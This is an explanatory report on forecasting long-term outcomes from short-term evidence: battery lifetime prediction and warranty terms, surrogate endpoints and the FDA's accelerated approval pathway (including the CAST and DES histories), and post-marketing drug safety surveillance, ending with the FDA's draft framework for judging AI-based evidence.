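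Laboratory tests can also underestimate how long batteries last. In *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime*, Geslin, Xu and colleagues compared the usual constant discharge with the varying currents of real driving, testing 92 cells over two years (DRIVEN Car Guide, *Harder, better, faster, longer*). At the same average current, cells lasted up to 38% more cycles when the current varied. For a typical car, constant-current tests would underestimate the battery's life by up to 195,000 km (corrected from miles in Geslin, Xu and colleagues' 2025 *Erratum*). Geslin told Technology Networks, in *Real World Data Shows EV Batteries Outperform Lab Predictions*, that cycling matters most for buses and delivery vans, but that time is the main cause of ageing in private cars, which are parked most of the day.

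Months of fast cycling can show which of two battery designs tolerates heavy use better, and may come close to predicting how long a delivery van's battery will last. Predicting whether a battery will last 15 years in a family car or a rarely used grid storage system depends mostly on storage tests and the curve used to extrapolate from them.

### How wide the intervals are

A single predicted lifetime is little help in setting a warranty, because the manufacturer needs to know how many batteries will fail before the warranty ends. Some models therefore give a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true lifetime about 95% of the time.

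Izabayo and Zhao (2026), in *MARS*, report how the width of these intervals changes as a cell ages. Four of the cells they used came from the CALCE battery group at the University of Maryland and lasted about 700 to 800 cycles. The other four came from NASA and lasted about 150.

| Stage of life | Average interval width, CALCE cells | Average interval width, NASA cells |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 371 cycles | 128 cycles |
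| Second quarter | 431 cycles | 140 cycles |
| Third quarter | 328 cycles | 145 cycles |
| Last quarter | 149 cycles | 142 cycles |
| Final 30 cycles | 3 cycles | 40 cycles |

The intervals are widest in the early and middle stages, when the model can't yet predict where the knee will occur, and narrow only near the end. A manufacturer has to set its warranty before the first stage begins.

The NASA intervals contained the true value every time, as expected of intervals almost as wide as the cells' entire lives. Part of that width comes from the method. A simpler neural network in the same comparison gave NASA intervals only 13 cycles wide that still contained the true value 97% of the time. On the CALCE cells, the simpler network's intervals were 24 cycles wide and contained the true value 93.5% of the time, slightly less often than they should.

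Izabayo and Zhao tested their intervals on these eight laboratory cells, which cover two chemistries, not on complete battery packs or cars. They also assume that a cell's future use will resemble its past use. *A Multi-Task Targeted Learning Framework for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health* (2026) evaluates a different model on the same eight cells, so good results in both papers are weaker evidence than they would be if the papers had used different cells. Pregowska and Marynowicz used more cells, from three sources, and estimated uncertainty from how much repeated predictions disagreed, but their tests were also limited to the laboratory. The error bars in the PBT paper show how much results varied over three training runs, so a buyer can't use them to judge how far off the prediction for one battery might be.

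### Batteries in service

No published study appears to have compared lifetime forecasts made from cells' first cycles with how the same kind of battery aged over years in a car or grid storage system. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine learning bridging battery field data and laboratory data* that most methods developed in the laboratory can't be applied directly to batteries in use, because the methods need measurements taken under controlled conditions. Their method aims to fill this gap, but the "field" data in their test are laboratory measurements at other temperatures and charge levels.

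Zhang and colleagues cite two projects that studied batteries in service. One measured home storage systems over several years, and the other predicted the end of life of batteries in off-grid solar systems. Both used data collected during use, so neither shows whether an early laboratory forecast would have come true.

*Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (Zhao and Træholt, 2026) provides the closest comparison, setting several laboratory tests beside records from a fleet of electric cars. Drivers ended 57% of charges with the battery at least 95% full, and cars with similar mileage differed widely in battery health. Zhao and Træholt conclude that laboratory testing is necessary but not sufficient for claims about real use. Even these fleet records provide little evidence about cars left parked for long periods, since the median car covered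 137 km a day.

### What to ask for before signing

A buyer should first settle what the lifetime figure means. The warranty needs to state the minimum capacity, the number of years, the allowed use and temperatures, and who will measure the result. The car's own display may not be good enough for that measurement. *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers* (2026) casts doubt on the health figures that cars report, and notes that cars on Volkswagen's MEB platform don't provide a health figure through the standard diagnostic port. Specifying an independent capacity test and its procedure in the contract would prevent many disputes.

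The supplier should show how well the model predicted the lifetimes of cells of the same chemistry and size outside its training data. Those cells should have been aged until their capacity fell to the warranty level, since a test that stops at 90% could miss a knee at 85%. The buyer also needs storage results at several temperatures and charge levels, and should ask how much the 15-year figure changes if capacity loss grows faster than the square root of time.

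The forecast should cover the whole pack. The cars in Zhao and Træholt's fleet have 96 cells in series, and the weakest cell can limit all the others. If each cell had a 1% chance of fading early, independently of the rest, 62% of packs would contain at least one cell that fades early.

An insurer also needs to know whether batteries would fail independently or together. Suppose it covers 10,000 cars and each battery has a 2% chance of failing under warranty. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 200 claims. But if 2% is the chance that the whole design has a knee the model missed, there is a 98% chance of no claims and a 2% chance of 10,000. The model's average error is the same in both cases, so the insurer should ask for evidence about the design as a whole and limit how many batteries of one design it covers.

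Finally, the supplier should keep some packs in ordinary use, test their capacity every year, and share the results with the buyer and insurer. If their capacity falls below the forecast in year three, the supplier can still change the charging limits on other packs and stop selling the design.

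## Drugs approved on early measurements

Researchers can't speed up a drug's long-term effects on patients the way a battery maker can wear out a cell in months. To learn sooner whether a drug works, they use proxies called *surrogate endpoints*. For example, tumour shrinkage often stands in for survival, and lower cholesterol for fewer heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves many drugs on such evidence, and for some of them it requires the company to find out later whether patients benefited.

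### Why regulators accept surrogates

Surrogate outcomes can shorten trials by years. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes eight trials of treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumour carries too much of a protein that makes it grow. It took about 6 years for 20% of the patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could therefore report results in about half the time.

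The FDA grants ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate, such as LDL cholesterol, because past studies show that the surrogate reliably predicts the effect of treatment (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). If a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval, but the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

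### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. Once we know what happened to a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the patient's risk. *Informed decision‐making* gives the criterion in symbols, which simplify to:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate of deaths (or other outcomes) at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. Together, these conditions mean that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome shows up in the surrogate.

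Suppose that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and that a new drug suppresses those beats. The drug also occasionally triggers a fatal heart rhythm, which adds four percentage points to every patient's risk of death. Researchers give the drug to 1,000 patients and compare them with 1,000 similar patients who don't take it.

| | Heartbeat becomes regular | Heartbeat stays irregular | Total deaths |
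|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500 patients, 10 die (2%) | 500 patients, 30 die (6%) | 40 |
| Drug | 900 patients, 54 die (6%) | 100 patients, 10 die (10%) | 64 |

With or without the drug, patients with a regular heartbeat are less likely to die than those with an irregular one. Someone who knew only this would expect the drug to cut deaths from 40 to 24, since it gives 400 more patients a regular heartbeat. The regular heartbeat prevents 16 deaths, but the drug's side effect causes 40. The surrogate fails Prentice's test because 6% of patients with a regular heartbeat die if they take the drug, compared with 2% if they don't.

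Few real surrogates could meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which reviews ways of evaluating surrogates, calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. Researchers now often compare whole trials instead. They estimate how much each treatment changed the surrogate and survival, then check whether the treatments with larger effects on one also had larger effects on the other. The result, called R², runs from 0, if the effect on the surrogate doesn't predict the effect on survival at all, to 1, if it predicts it perfectly.

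Comparing treatment effects across trials can give a very different answer from comparing patients. Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and sometimes the surgeon then finds no remaining cancer. Buyse and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 trials and 11,955 patients in which patients with no remaining cancer had a 56% lower rate of relapse or death than the others. But treatments that made more tumours disappear did not reliably prevent more relapses or deaths, and the R² between these two effects was only 0.03. In the HER2-positive trials, by contrast, the R² between the effects on relapse-free survival and overall survival was 0.85.

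One explanation for the low figure is that patients with less aggressive cancers tend to do well on both measures, whatever drug they take. Doctors may also give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, which brings their outcomes closer to those of other patients. An AI model trained on the records of these 11,955 patients could predict very well who will relapse and still be unable to predict which new drug will prevent relapses.

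A surrogate that has passed the test across trials can still stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, doctors once had few options after a tumour started growing again. A drug's effect on the time before regrowth then predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the relationship weakened because more patients went on to receive other effective treatments. They also warn that results from older drugs may not apply to a drug that works in a new way. A battery model faces the same problem of distribution shift with a new chemistry.

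### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors had good reason to think extra heartbeats were a useful surrogate for the risk of death. Heart attack survivors who had more of them were more likely to die, even after researchers accounted for how well the heart pumped. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and the FDA had approved both drugs for certain rhythm disorders. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that drug companies marketed the two drugs vigorously and that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989.

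The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. After a pilot study of about 500 patients, 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor, but few or no symptoms.

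The study also included a third drug, moricizine. The researchers first gave each patient one or more of the three drugs to see whether any would suppress the extra beats. By March 30, 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients and found a drug that suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients, who had already shown the response doctors were hoping for, entered the main trial. The researchers randomly assigned each one to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were getting.

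*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, or non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The trial's safety board reviewed the figures on April 11, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs later that month. *Final Report CAST Study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

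Doctors would have struggled to notice this in their own practice. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 1.5 deaths in 10 months if they took the drugs and 0.6 if they didn't, and some heart attack survivors die whatever they take. Milder side effects would not have alerted doctors either, because in the trial's final analysis, fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. The researchers still could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

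Moricizine did no better. The follow-up trial, CAST-II, ended early after 17 of 665 patients died or had cardiac arrests in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. Beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, do help heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats live longer, but Maloney notes that this benefit seems unrelated to suppressing the extra beats. Doctors relying on the surrogate could therefore have chosen a harmful drug over a helpful one.

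CAST's result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied it to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Permission with a duty to confirm

CAST took place because a government agency sponsored it. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, the company that sells the drug must run the confirmatory trial. The FDA can convert the drug to regular approval if the trial shows a benefit, or withdraw permission to market it for the use tested if it doesn't. The drug's other approved uses can continue, so researchers usually count "drug-indication pairs", meaning one drug for one use.

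*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) identified 129 cancer drug-indication pairs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. Forty-six were approved by the end of 2017 and had more than five years of follow-up. Of these, 20 (43%) had helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years.

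The FDA therefore converted at least nine of the 46 without a confirmatory trial showing either benefit. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among the 129 pairs. The FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies), and 7 on how often tumours shrank, usually along with how long the response lasted. It converted the remaining one despite a negative trial. In 30 of the 48, the regular approval was for a different use from the original, such as an earlier stage of treatment, so the trial may not have shown whether the drug helped in its original use.

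Progression-free survival may matter to patients in its own right, and a drug can extend life even if a trial can't show it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which shrinks the difference in survival. But when the FDA converts a drug to regular approval without knowing whether it extends life, anyone is less likely to find out later. Cliff points out in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the agency then finds it harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug.

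Liu and other colleagues published a similar study of other diseases in 2025. It covered 50 products, including 12 vaccines, that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. According to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals*, 19 (38%) had converted to regular approval, 3 (6%) had been withdrawn, and 28 (56%) were still waiting. Those 28 had been on the market for a median of 3.7 years, so some were not yet overdue for conversion. Ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogates, and seven products converted on the same measure used for their accelerated approval. Repeating a measurement can confirm that a drug changes the surrogate, but it provides no new evidence that the surrogate predicts how patients will fare.

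### The case for approving early

Some drugs that get accelerated approval will turn out not to work. If all of them worked, the FDA would probably be making patients wait too long for effective drugs. The pathway gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia. Merck, which makes the cancer drug Keytruda, says the pathway made the drug available about three years sooner.

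In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who received cancer drugs for 90 uses with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They modelled the benefit by applying survival results from trials to the number of patients who took each drug before the FDA made a final decision on it. They estimated that early access had added about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or roughly five months per patient.

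Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gains. Of the 90 uses, 41 added nothing and four appeared to shorten lives. About 17% of the patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. If early access had lasted no more than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost would have been about $179,000 per year of life gained. Patients who died of their cancer during a longer wait might have accepted a high risk of taking a useless drug, but they would still have benefited from faster trials.

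Bad drugs also seem to be leaving the market sooner. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved from 2013 to 2017. That probably overstates the improvement, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by the time of the study. The number of withdrawals is better evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 6 cancer uses withdrawn between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then, most of them voluntarily at the FDA's request.

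### The powers Congress added in 2022

Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, few want to join a trial in which they might not receive it. The lymphoma drug Folotyn received accelerated approval in 2009, before its confirmatory trials had begun. Enrolment became harder as doctors adopted the drug, and the current trial is not due to finish until 2030. In 2022, government inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were past their original completion dates.

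In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval or within a set time afterwards. Companies must now report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug. Under FDA guidance, a trial counts as under way if it has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and is making enough progress to meet that date.

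There is some evidence that starting confirmatory trials early shortens the wait for full approval. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted from accelerated to full approval. The median time to conversion was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun before accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it hadn't. Differences between the drugs may explain part of the gap, since those that extended survival also converted sooner. Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients treat a long delay as a warning.

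The FDA used the first power in March 2024, when it rejected two applications for Regeneron's blood cancer drug odronextamab. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports that the company's confirmatory trials had not got beyond an initial safety phase. The agency has been more flexible with rare diseases. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, because it strengthened a thigh muscle. Fewer than 150 Americans have the disease, and the company had hoped to fund the confirmatory trial with money from the approval. The FDA gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients.

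Disputed withdrawals may also have become faster. Before the new law, the maker of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, fought the FDA for 30 months. Under the new procedure, the FDA removed the blood cancer drug Pepaxto seven months after proposing to do so. But the maker of Avastin contested the withdrawal of its breast cancer use for only 11 months under the old rules, and three cases are too few to show how much the law has helped. In September 2026, the FDA withdrew Zepzelca's accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer after a confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

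The FDA still has to decide when to use these powers. In 2024, a confirmatory trial of the liver drug Ocaliva failed to show fewer deaths or transplants, and some patients taking the drug had serious liver injuries. The FDA refused regular approval but left the drug on the market because a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial looked better. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the company to withdraw Ocaliva.

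Elevidys is a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still granted regular approval for patients who could walk, citing improvements on secondary measures, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency went outside the usual withdrawal process and demanded that the company stop all shipments, but then allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

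Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after approving drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue.

Companies can also avoid the duty to confirm a drug's benefit if the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate from the start. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs, which found that this was common. The share of approvals that relied mainly on tumour response rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 43% in 2021–2025, while the share that relied on overall survival fell from 40% to 19%. The powers Congress granted in 2022 apply only to accelerated approvals, so the FDA can't use them to make a company confirm the benefit of a drug that already has regular approval.

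## Watching for drug harms that appear years later

CAST exposed its drugs' harm within ten months because the extra deaths were frequent and the trial had a placebo group for comparison. Trials are much worse at finding rare harms, and short trials cannot find harms that take many years to develop. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, and they have also begun to consider AI predictions of safety.

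### What a trial cannot see

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 3,000 people and none of them develops liver failure. The drug could still cause it. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all 3,000 escape is (1 − p)^3000. Statisticians usually take as an upper limit the risk that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 3,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. This is an example of the rule of three: if no cases occur among n patients, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. If a million people went on to take the drug, as many as 1,000 could develop liver failure.

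Companies often test a drug on fewer people than this, especially for long periods. For drugs that treat lasting but non-life-threatening conditions, ICH's 1994 guideline E1 suggests testing them on about 1,500 people, of whom only 100 need to take the drug for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular reaction, the risk over a year could still be 3%.

The rule of three assumes that any case would be recognized as caused by the drug, but heart attacks also happen without it. If 1% of patients have one each year without the drug and 1.2% have one with it, a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group would have, on average, 18 heart attacks on the drug and 15 on placebo. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, yet among a million users it would mean 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

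The rule also covers only the period in which researchers watched the patients. If a drug causes a cancer that first appears after 15 years, a one-year trial will find no cases, however many patients it enrolls, even if the true risk is 1 in 2. Researchers often add up patient-years, which can hide this problem. Following 3,000 people for one year and following 200 people for 15 years both provide 3,000 patient-years, but only the group of 200 could reveal the cancer. Even if none of those 200 people developed it, the true risk could still be 1.5%.

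### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a cheap synthetic oestrogen that British chemists first made in 1938. In the 1940s, American doctors began giving it to pregnant women because they believed that low hormone levels caused miscarriages. In 1953, William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a placebo-controlled trial of more than 1,600 women, which found that DES did not prevent miscarriage. Many doctors kept prescribing it until 1971. By common estimates, 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed, mothers and children combined.

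Babies exposed to DES before birth usually looked healthy, and the drug's worst effect took two decades to appear. Thalidomide, another drug that women took during pregnancy, caused malformations that were obvious at birth, and doctors identified the cause within a few years of the drug's launch.

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at one Boston hospital saw seven young women, aged 15 to 22, with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer almost unknown at that age. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer added an eighth patient from another hospital and looked for a cause. They used a case-control study, which starts with people who have a disease and compares their pasts with those of similar people who don't. For each patient they found four women born in the same hospital within a few days of her, and they interviewed all 40 mothers. They published the results in the *New England Journal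 of Medicine* in April 1971:

| During or before the pregnancy, the mother | Mothers of the 8 patients | Mothers of the 32 other women |
|---|---|---|
| Took DES | 7 | 0 |
| Had lost an earlier pregnancy | 6 | 5 |
| Bled during this pregnancy | 3 | 1 |

In seven of the eight groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES, and it was always the patient's mother. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance of this would be (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000.

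The study could be so small because it started after the 20-year delay had passed. Later research put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for exposed daughters. By the rule of three, researchers following exposed daughters from birth would have needed about 3,000 of them, for more than 20 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The small case-control study also worked only because the cancer was so rare in unexposed young women. If DES had added the same 1 in 1,000 to the risk of a common cancer, a study of eight patients would not have detected the increase.

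The table also shows a possible objection. Doctors gave DES to women who had already lost pregnancies or were bleeding, so whatever caused those problems might also have caused the cancer. This problem is called *confounding*. A difference between the people who took a drug and those who didn't affects the outcome, and its effect can be mistaken for the drug's. The Chicago trial helped to answer this objection, because the women's medical histories had not determined who received DES. In the 1970s, researchers traced the children from that trial and found abnormal glandular tissue in the vagina, a change associated with the cancer, far more often in the daughters of women who had taken DES. They could do this only because someone had kept the list of which women took DES for more than 20 years after the trial.

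A second study in 1971 found five more patients through New York State's cancer registry, and all five of their mothers had taken DES or a similar hormone. That November, the FDA warned doctors not to prescribe DES during pregnancy.

A system that relied on doctors and patients to report side effects would probably have missed the link between DES and these cancers. The patients had never taken the drug. Their gynaecologists had no reason to ask what their mothers had been prescribed two decades earlier, and the obstetricians who wrote the prescriptions never saw the cancers. Many mothers didn't know what was in their pills. According to later accounts, the researchers asked about DES because one patient's mother had asked a doctor whether it was to blame, and that doctor happened to be treating several of these patients.

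DES also caused harms that were much more common than the cancer but harder to trace, because a doctor treating one infertile woman could not have told that DES was the cause. In 2011, Robert Hoover and colleagues reported on about 4,600 exposed daughters and 1,900 unexposed women. Of the exposed women, 33% had experienced infertility, compared with 16% of the unexposed women. Among those who became pregnant, 53% of the exposed women had had a premature birth, compared with 18% of the unexposed women.

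### Reports from doctors and patients

Regulators still rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which people send to the manufacturer or the regulator when they suspect that a drug caused a problem. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for most doctors and patients, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. PharmTech (2026) reported in March that a new FDA system was replacing seven databases and would publish reports in real time instead of every quarter.

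Nobody can read so many reports closely, so analysts look for drugs that have an unusual share of one kind. Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 498,000 | 500,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.4% of those about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 2% divided by 0.4%, or 5. A common rule, proposed by British researchers in 2001, flags a drug for investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

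The table doesn't include the number of people who took each drug, so nobody can calculate a risk from it. A ratio of 5 therefore does not mean that the new drug makes liver failure five times as likely. If two drugs cause liver failure equally often but one causes fewer headaches, that one will have fewer reports of other problems, and so a higher ratio.

Most side effects are never reported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. This wouldn't change the ratio if every reaction to every drug were equally likely to be missed, but doctors are less likely to suspect a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago. If they therefore reported only a quarter as many of the new drug's liver failures, the table would show 5 cases instead of 20, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3, too low to attract attention. For DES and vaginal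 cancer, the number of cases reported would probably have been zero, since a report normally lists the drugs that the patient took, not those her mother took before she was born.

### Searching health records

In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could look for harms without waiting for reports. After a pilot, the agency launched the full system, called Sentinel, in 2016. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes strokes, it sends each organisation the same program, which counts the strokes among people who took the drug and among a comparison group. The organisations send back summary results instead of patients' complete records.

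Sentinel's great advantage over spontaneous reports is that it counts everyone who took the drug, including those who had no problems. For example, after the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, the agency received a large number of reports of serious bleeding. But an analysis by the Sentinel pilot found that new users of dabigatran bled less often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, so they were probably less likely to report bleeding in patients who took it.

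That analysis did not fully account for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2015, FDA researchers published a study of about 134,000 older people on Medicare, matched for age, illnesses and other characteristics. Those on dabigatran had 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and gut than those on warfarin, but 66% less bleeding inside the skull. Matching can only remove differences that appear in the records, and insurance claims often don't show whether someone smokes, how severe a disease is, or why a doctor chose one drug over another.

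Sentinel is also weak at finding late harms, because Americans often change insurers. If 20% of patients leave a health plan each year, fewer than 4% will still be in it after 15 years. An insurer might have a complete record of a patient's cancer treatment but no record of the drug that caused the cancer. To repeat the DES study with Sentinel, the FDA would also need to link the daughters' records to their mothers' prescriptions from 20 years earlier.

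### Registries and 15-year follow-up

A registry is a list of people with something in common, such as a disease or a treatment, that researchers use to track their health over time. Cancer registries try to record every case in a region, which is how New York found its DES patients so quickly. Pregnancy registries enrol women who took a particular drug and record how their babies develop. Pregnancy registries usually depend on volunteers, who may differ from other patients, and many of these registries stop following the children long before a harm like that of DES could appear.

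Gene therapies have the longest planned follow-up. Some insert genes into a patient's chromosomes, where they can switch on a cancer-causing gene. In early trials in Paris and London, 5 of 20 children treated for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia, some years later. The FDA's 2020 guidance recommends that companies follow patients for 15 years after this kind of treatment and for up to 15 years after gene editing. It recommends at least one visit a year for the first five years, after which companies can check on patients by phone or questionnaire.

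Following trial participants for years can find harms that ordinary surveillance might miss. By 2024, researchers had found blood cancers in 7 of the 67 boys treated in trials of Skysona, a gene therapy for a rare brain disease. They knew exactly who had received the treatment and regularly tested the boys' blood. The risk was also very high. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would probably have produced no cases in such a small group.

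The evidence weakens as patients drop out. If a trial treats 100 people and loses 5% of those remaining each year, it will have 46 after 15 years. If none of them has developed cancer, the risk could still be as high as about 6.5%, compared with 3% if everyone had stayed. The result will also be biased if people who become ill are more likely to drop out. The company also has to last 15 years. Skysona's maker, bluebird bio, ran short of money and was sold to private investors in 2025, less than three years after the drug's approval.

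### How the FDA judges AI evidence

Drug companies already use AI in the evidence they send to regulators. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January 2025, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* proposed a way to judge such evidence. It covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models that companies use to discover drugs.

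The proposal has seven steps. The company defines the question, specifies what the model will do, and assesses the risk of relying on it. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. The FDA gives the example of "Drug A", which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict which participants are unlikely to have the reaction, so that they can go home. The decision would rely on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high and the company must provide strong evidence. If the model were used to check how full the vials were, and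 staff also measured a sample from each batch, the risk would be medium.

The draft calls for evidence of how well the model's predictions match observed outcomes in data that the developers did not use to build it. For Drug A, the company can get this evidence easily. The earlier trials recorded who had a reaction in the first 24 hours, so the company can backtest the model against those results.

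The same test is much harder if the model predicts that a new drug won't cause cancer within 15 years. The only patients with 15 years of outcomes took older drugs, which may cause cancer in different ways or not at all. If a model isn't credible enough, the FDA suggests relying on it less and adding other evidence, but there may be no other evidence about a new drug's effects in the fifteenth year.

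The framework is also not in force. In 2026, Henderson reported in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. Even a final version would be only a recommendation. In July 2026, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact at the FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency's AI work.

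### Replacing animal tests

The FDA also wants computer models to replace some animal testing. Its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, proposes combining AI models that predict toxicity, simulations of how a drug moves through the body, and human cells grown in the laboratory. The agency plans to start with monoclonal antibodies, a type of drug made from immune proteins, and aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years.

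There are good reasons to look for alternatives to animal safety tests. In 2006, the antibody TGN1412 caused multiple organ failure in six healthy volunteers, although monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times higher. The FDA says that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals never win approval, but this is weaker evidence against the safety tests, since many of those drugs failed because they didn't work in people. Animal tests have also given useful warnings. In 1938, the year chemists first made DES, the French researcher Antoine Lacassagne reported that it caused breast cancer in mice.

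A year later, FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) rated all eight goals it assessed as achieved or exceeded. Draft guidance now lets companies skip six-month primate studies of many antibodies if a three-month study and other evidence raise no concerns. The agency had also qualified its first AI tool for drug development, but that tool helps doctors score liver biopsies in trials and does not predict toxicity. In September, FDA (2026) issued a rule clarifying that companies may use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before human trials.

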